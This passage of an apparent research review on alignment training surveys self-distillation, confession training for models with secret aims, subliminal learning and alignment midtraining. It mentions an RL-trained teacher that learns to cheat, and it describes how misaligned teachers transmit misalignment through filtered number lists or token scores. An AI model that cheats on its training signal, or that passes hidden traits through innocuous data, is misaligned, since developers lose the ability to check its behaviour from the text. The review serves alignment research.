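If the model confesses one time in a thousand, training on a demonstrated confession pushes it toward confessing a thousand times more strongly than reinforcement learning on one of its own responses does on average. Algorithms such as GRPO narrow this gap by rescaling rewards, but only for batches that contain a confession.

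Outside data can supply a behavior the model lacks. That may be why training on STAR-1's refusals made one model safer than training on its own refusals did, and why Zephyr at first gained more from a dataset's responses than from its own. Self-report fine-tuning supplies the behavior less directly. It teaches the model to confess on simple factual questions, where examples are easy to write, and relies on this carrying over to secret aims, so nobody has to collect confessions of those.

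### What a self-teacher can't pass on

An instruction can make a rare behavior common enough to sample, but even a student that matches its instructed teacher perfectly changes only as much as the instruction changed the teacher. Fu and colleagues' flip rate is one measure of this limit for refusals. A self-teacher can also do harm when its prompt contains information the student won't have.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied this in mathematics. Their teacher was a copy of the student with the solution in its prompt. They counted how many times ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", appeared in responses by the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen to 100 problems.

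| In the model's prompt | Correct | Words of doubt per response | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 182.5 | 13,054 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 159.8 | 12,036 |
| Solution with its reasoning | 98% | 8.8 | 1,873 |

When the model could see the full solution, it had little need to check its work. Kim and colleagues then ran SFT on 800 correct responses that the model had written without help, and separately on 800 correct responses that it had written with the full solution. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided responses and to 20.2% after training on the aided ones. The model had written both sets itself, but the aided responses taught it to write as if it had already been given the solution.

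Sampling from the student during training didn't solve the problem. When the teacher with the full solution scored the student's own responses, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers also used the student's own responses, but it raised accuracy slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. The harm therefore came from the teacher's feedback rather than from on-policy sampling. Kim and colleagues also penalized the ten words directly during reinforcement learning, and accuracy fell again, though by less. Updating the teacher along with the student made things worse, because each became more confident in turn.

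The same method does well on narrower tasks. Kim and colleagues point to a chemistry dataset with only six kinds of question, where earlier work found that self-distillation made models more accurate and more concise. A model needs to question and check its answers when the test questions differ from the training questions, but not when they are similar, so in-domain scores would miss the harm from losing that habit.

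Safety training can also give the teacher information the student lacks, as when the teacher's instructions reveal that a request is harmful. The teacher's feedback may then discourage the student from checking for itself, so the student confidently refuses familiar requests but judges unfamiliar ones badly. In honesty training, a teacher that is given the answer could likewise train the student not to say "I'm not sure".

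### Traits that come back with the data

A model's samples can also carry traits that don't show in the text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In their best-known test, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then used SFT to train a student, which started from the same model, on the lists. The student came to prefer owls, and misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way.

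Their theory explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student both begin with parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher has since moved a small step $\Delta$. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the training text respond to small parameter changes. To first order, the two models' outputs differ by $J\Delta$, so a training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own is

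$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

The student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that this result covers only a single step from the shared starting point. The result also doesn't cover a student with different parameters, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports much weaker transfer between different models.

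Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reproduces it on seven new tasks. But Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. The effect also depended on the prompt. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers about favorite animals, compared with 9% before. Without the system prompt used in training, the figure was at most 13%.

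On-policy distillation doesn't prevent this kind of transfer. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made a teacher misaligned by training it on harmful answers of one narrow type, such as bad medical advice. The student started from the same aligned model as the teacher. It answered ordinary prompts, and the teacher scored each token. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 67.2%, compared with 57.6% after SFT on the teacher's filtered responses. When the prompts were mathematics problems, the rate was about 25% with both methods. Discarding the student's misaligned responses, which were 15% to 20% of the total, before each update made no difference.

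Askin and colleagues also varied the teacher and the text separately. The teacher determined which kinds of misalignment the student picked up, and the text affected how much it picked up. Training a misaligned student with an aligned teacher in the same way removed almost all of the misalignment. These experiments also used LoRA, so they don't show whether the effect holds under full-parameter training.

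For safety training with a self-teacher, the main question is what else the teacher has learned. An unaltered copy of the starting model has no traits that the student lacks. A copy later trained with reinforcement learning might have learned to cheat, and could pass that on through its scores for harmless text. An instruction given to the teacher may also change more of its behavior than intended. A teacher from another model family carries less of this risk, though its text fits the student less well.

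### Documents about good behavior

Outside data can be documents instead of responses. In alignment midtraining, developers continue a model's pretraining on documents about how AI systems behave or ought to behave, such as stories, news articles and explanations of a set of principles. They then fine-tune the model, hoping that the documents will change how it generalizes from the fine-tuning examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) introduced one such set of documents, about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, and found that models trained on stories of good behavior behaved better.

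OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested those documents on a model the size of o4-mini. One copy of the model trained on about 340 million tokens of documents in which AI systems act well, a second on a similar amount in which they act badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through the same reasoning training, which included no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. The copy trained on documents about good behavior and the copy trained on documents about bad behavior scored about the same on five of seven chat tests, and each scored higher on one of the other two. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tests with tools, average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that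 documents of either kind may make alignment a more prominent topic for the model, so that the model learns more from later training.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had more success. Documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about a well-behaved AI, cut misbehavior in their agentic tests to less than a third. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's documents explained the principles behind good behavior, while OpenAI's mostly showed fictional systems choosing well or badly. OpenAI also left out the safety training that such documents might have strengthened.

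Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how documents and later examples interact. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by a charter of fairness rules or by the lowest price. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favor the lowest price cut this to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before.

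When the later examples left out a rule, GLM-4.5-Air followed it 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% without them. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' worked examples of those rules with general descriptions.

In one of their comparisons, which used a Gemma 4 model that answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when SFT came next, but by only 8 when reinforcement learning did. Both kinds of training used tasks that rewarded the charter and price motives equally. On-policy learning from its own attempts therefore didn't help the model act on the principles it had read about, and seems to have led it towards price instead.

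### What these results count against

The honesty experiment is the most striking of these cases, but it does not refute the argument for on-policy data, because both models copied confessions that researchers had written and probably practiced different behavior before confessing. It is evidence against the common assumption that examples teach more simply because the model wrote part of them. Who wrote an example may matter less than what the model has to do in it.

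Kim and colleagues' results are a stronger objection. Their student wrote its own responses and learned from a copy of itself, yet its performance on new problems fell sharply. The argument for on-policy data must therefore also require feedback that suits what the student knows. Given the experiments on subliminal learning, it must also require that the teacher has no unwanted traits to pass on, which we can't establish by checking the text.

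Midtraining documents are meant to affect how a model generalizes from fine-tuning examples that fit more than one motive. Sampling those examples on-policy can't determine which motive the model learns. Arguments about matching prefixes hardly apply to midtraining, because the documents aren't meant to teach the model which token to write next in a conversation.

Training can ease the shortage of good samples. Once outside examples had made confessions common enough to sample, training could switch to rewarding the model's own confessions, as in the refusal training that begins with a light round of SFT. For honesty, this second stage could also reward correct first answers as well as truthful reports about them, which might restore the accuracy lost by training on outside errors.
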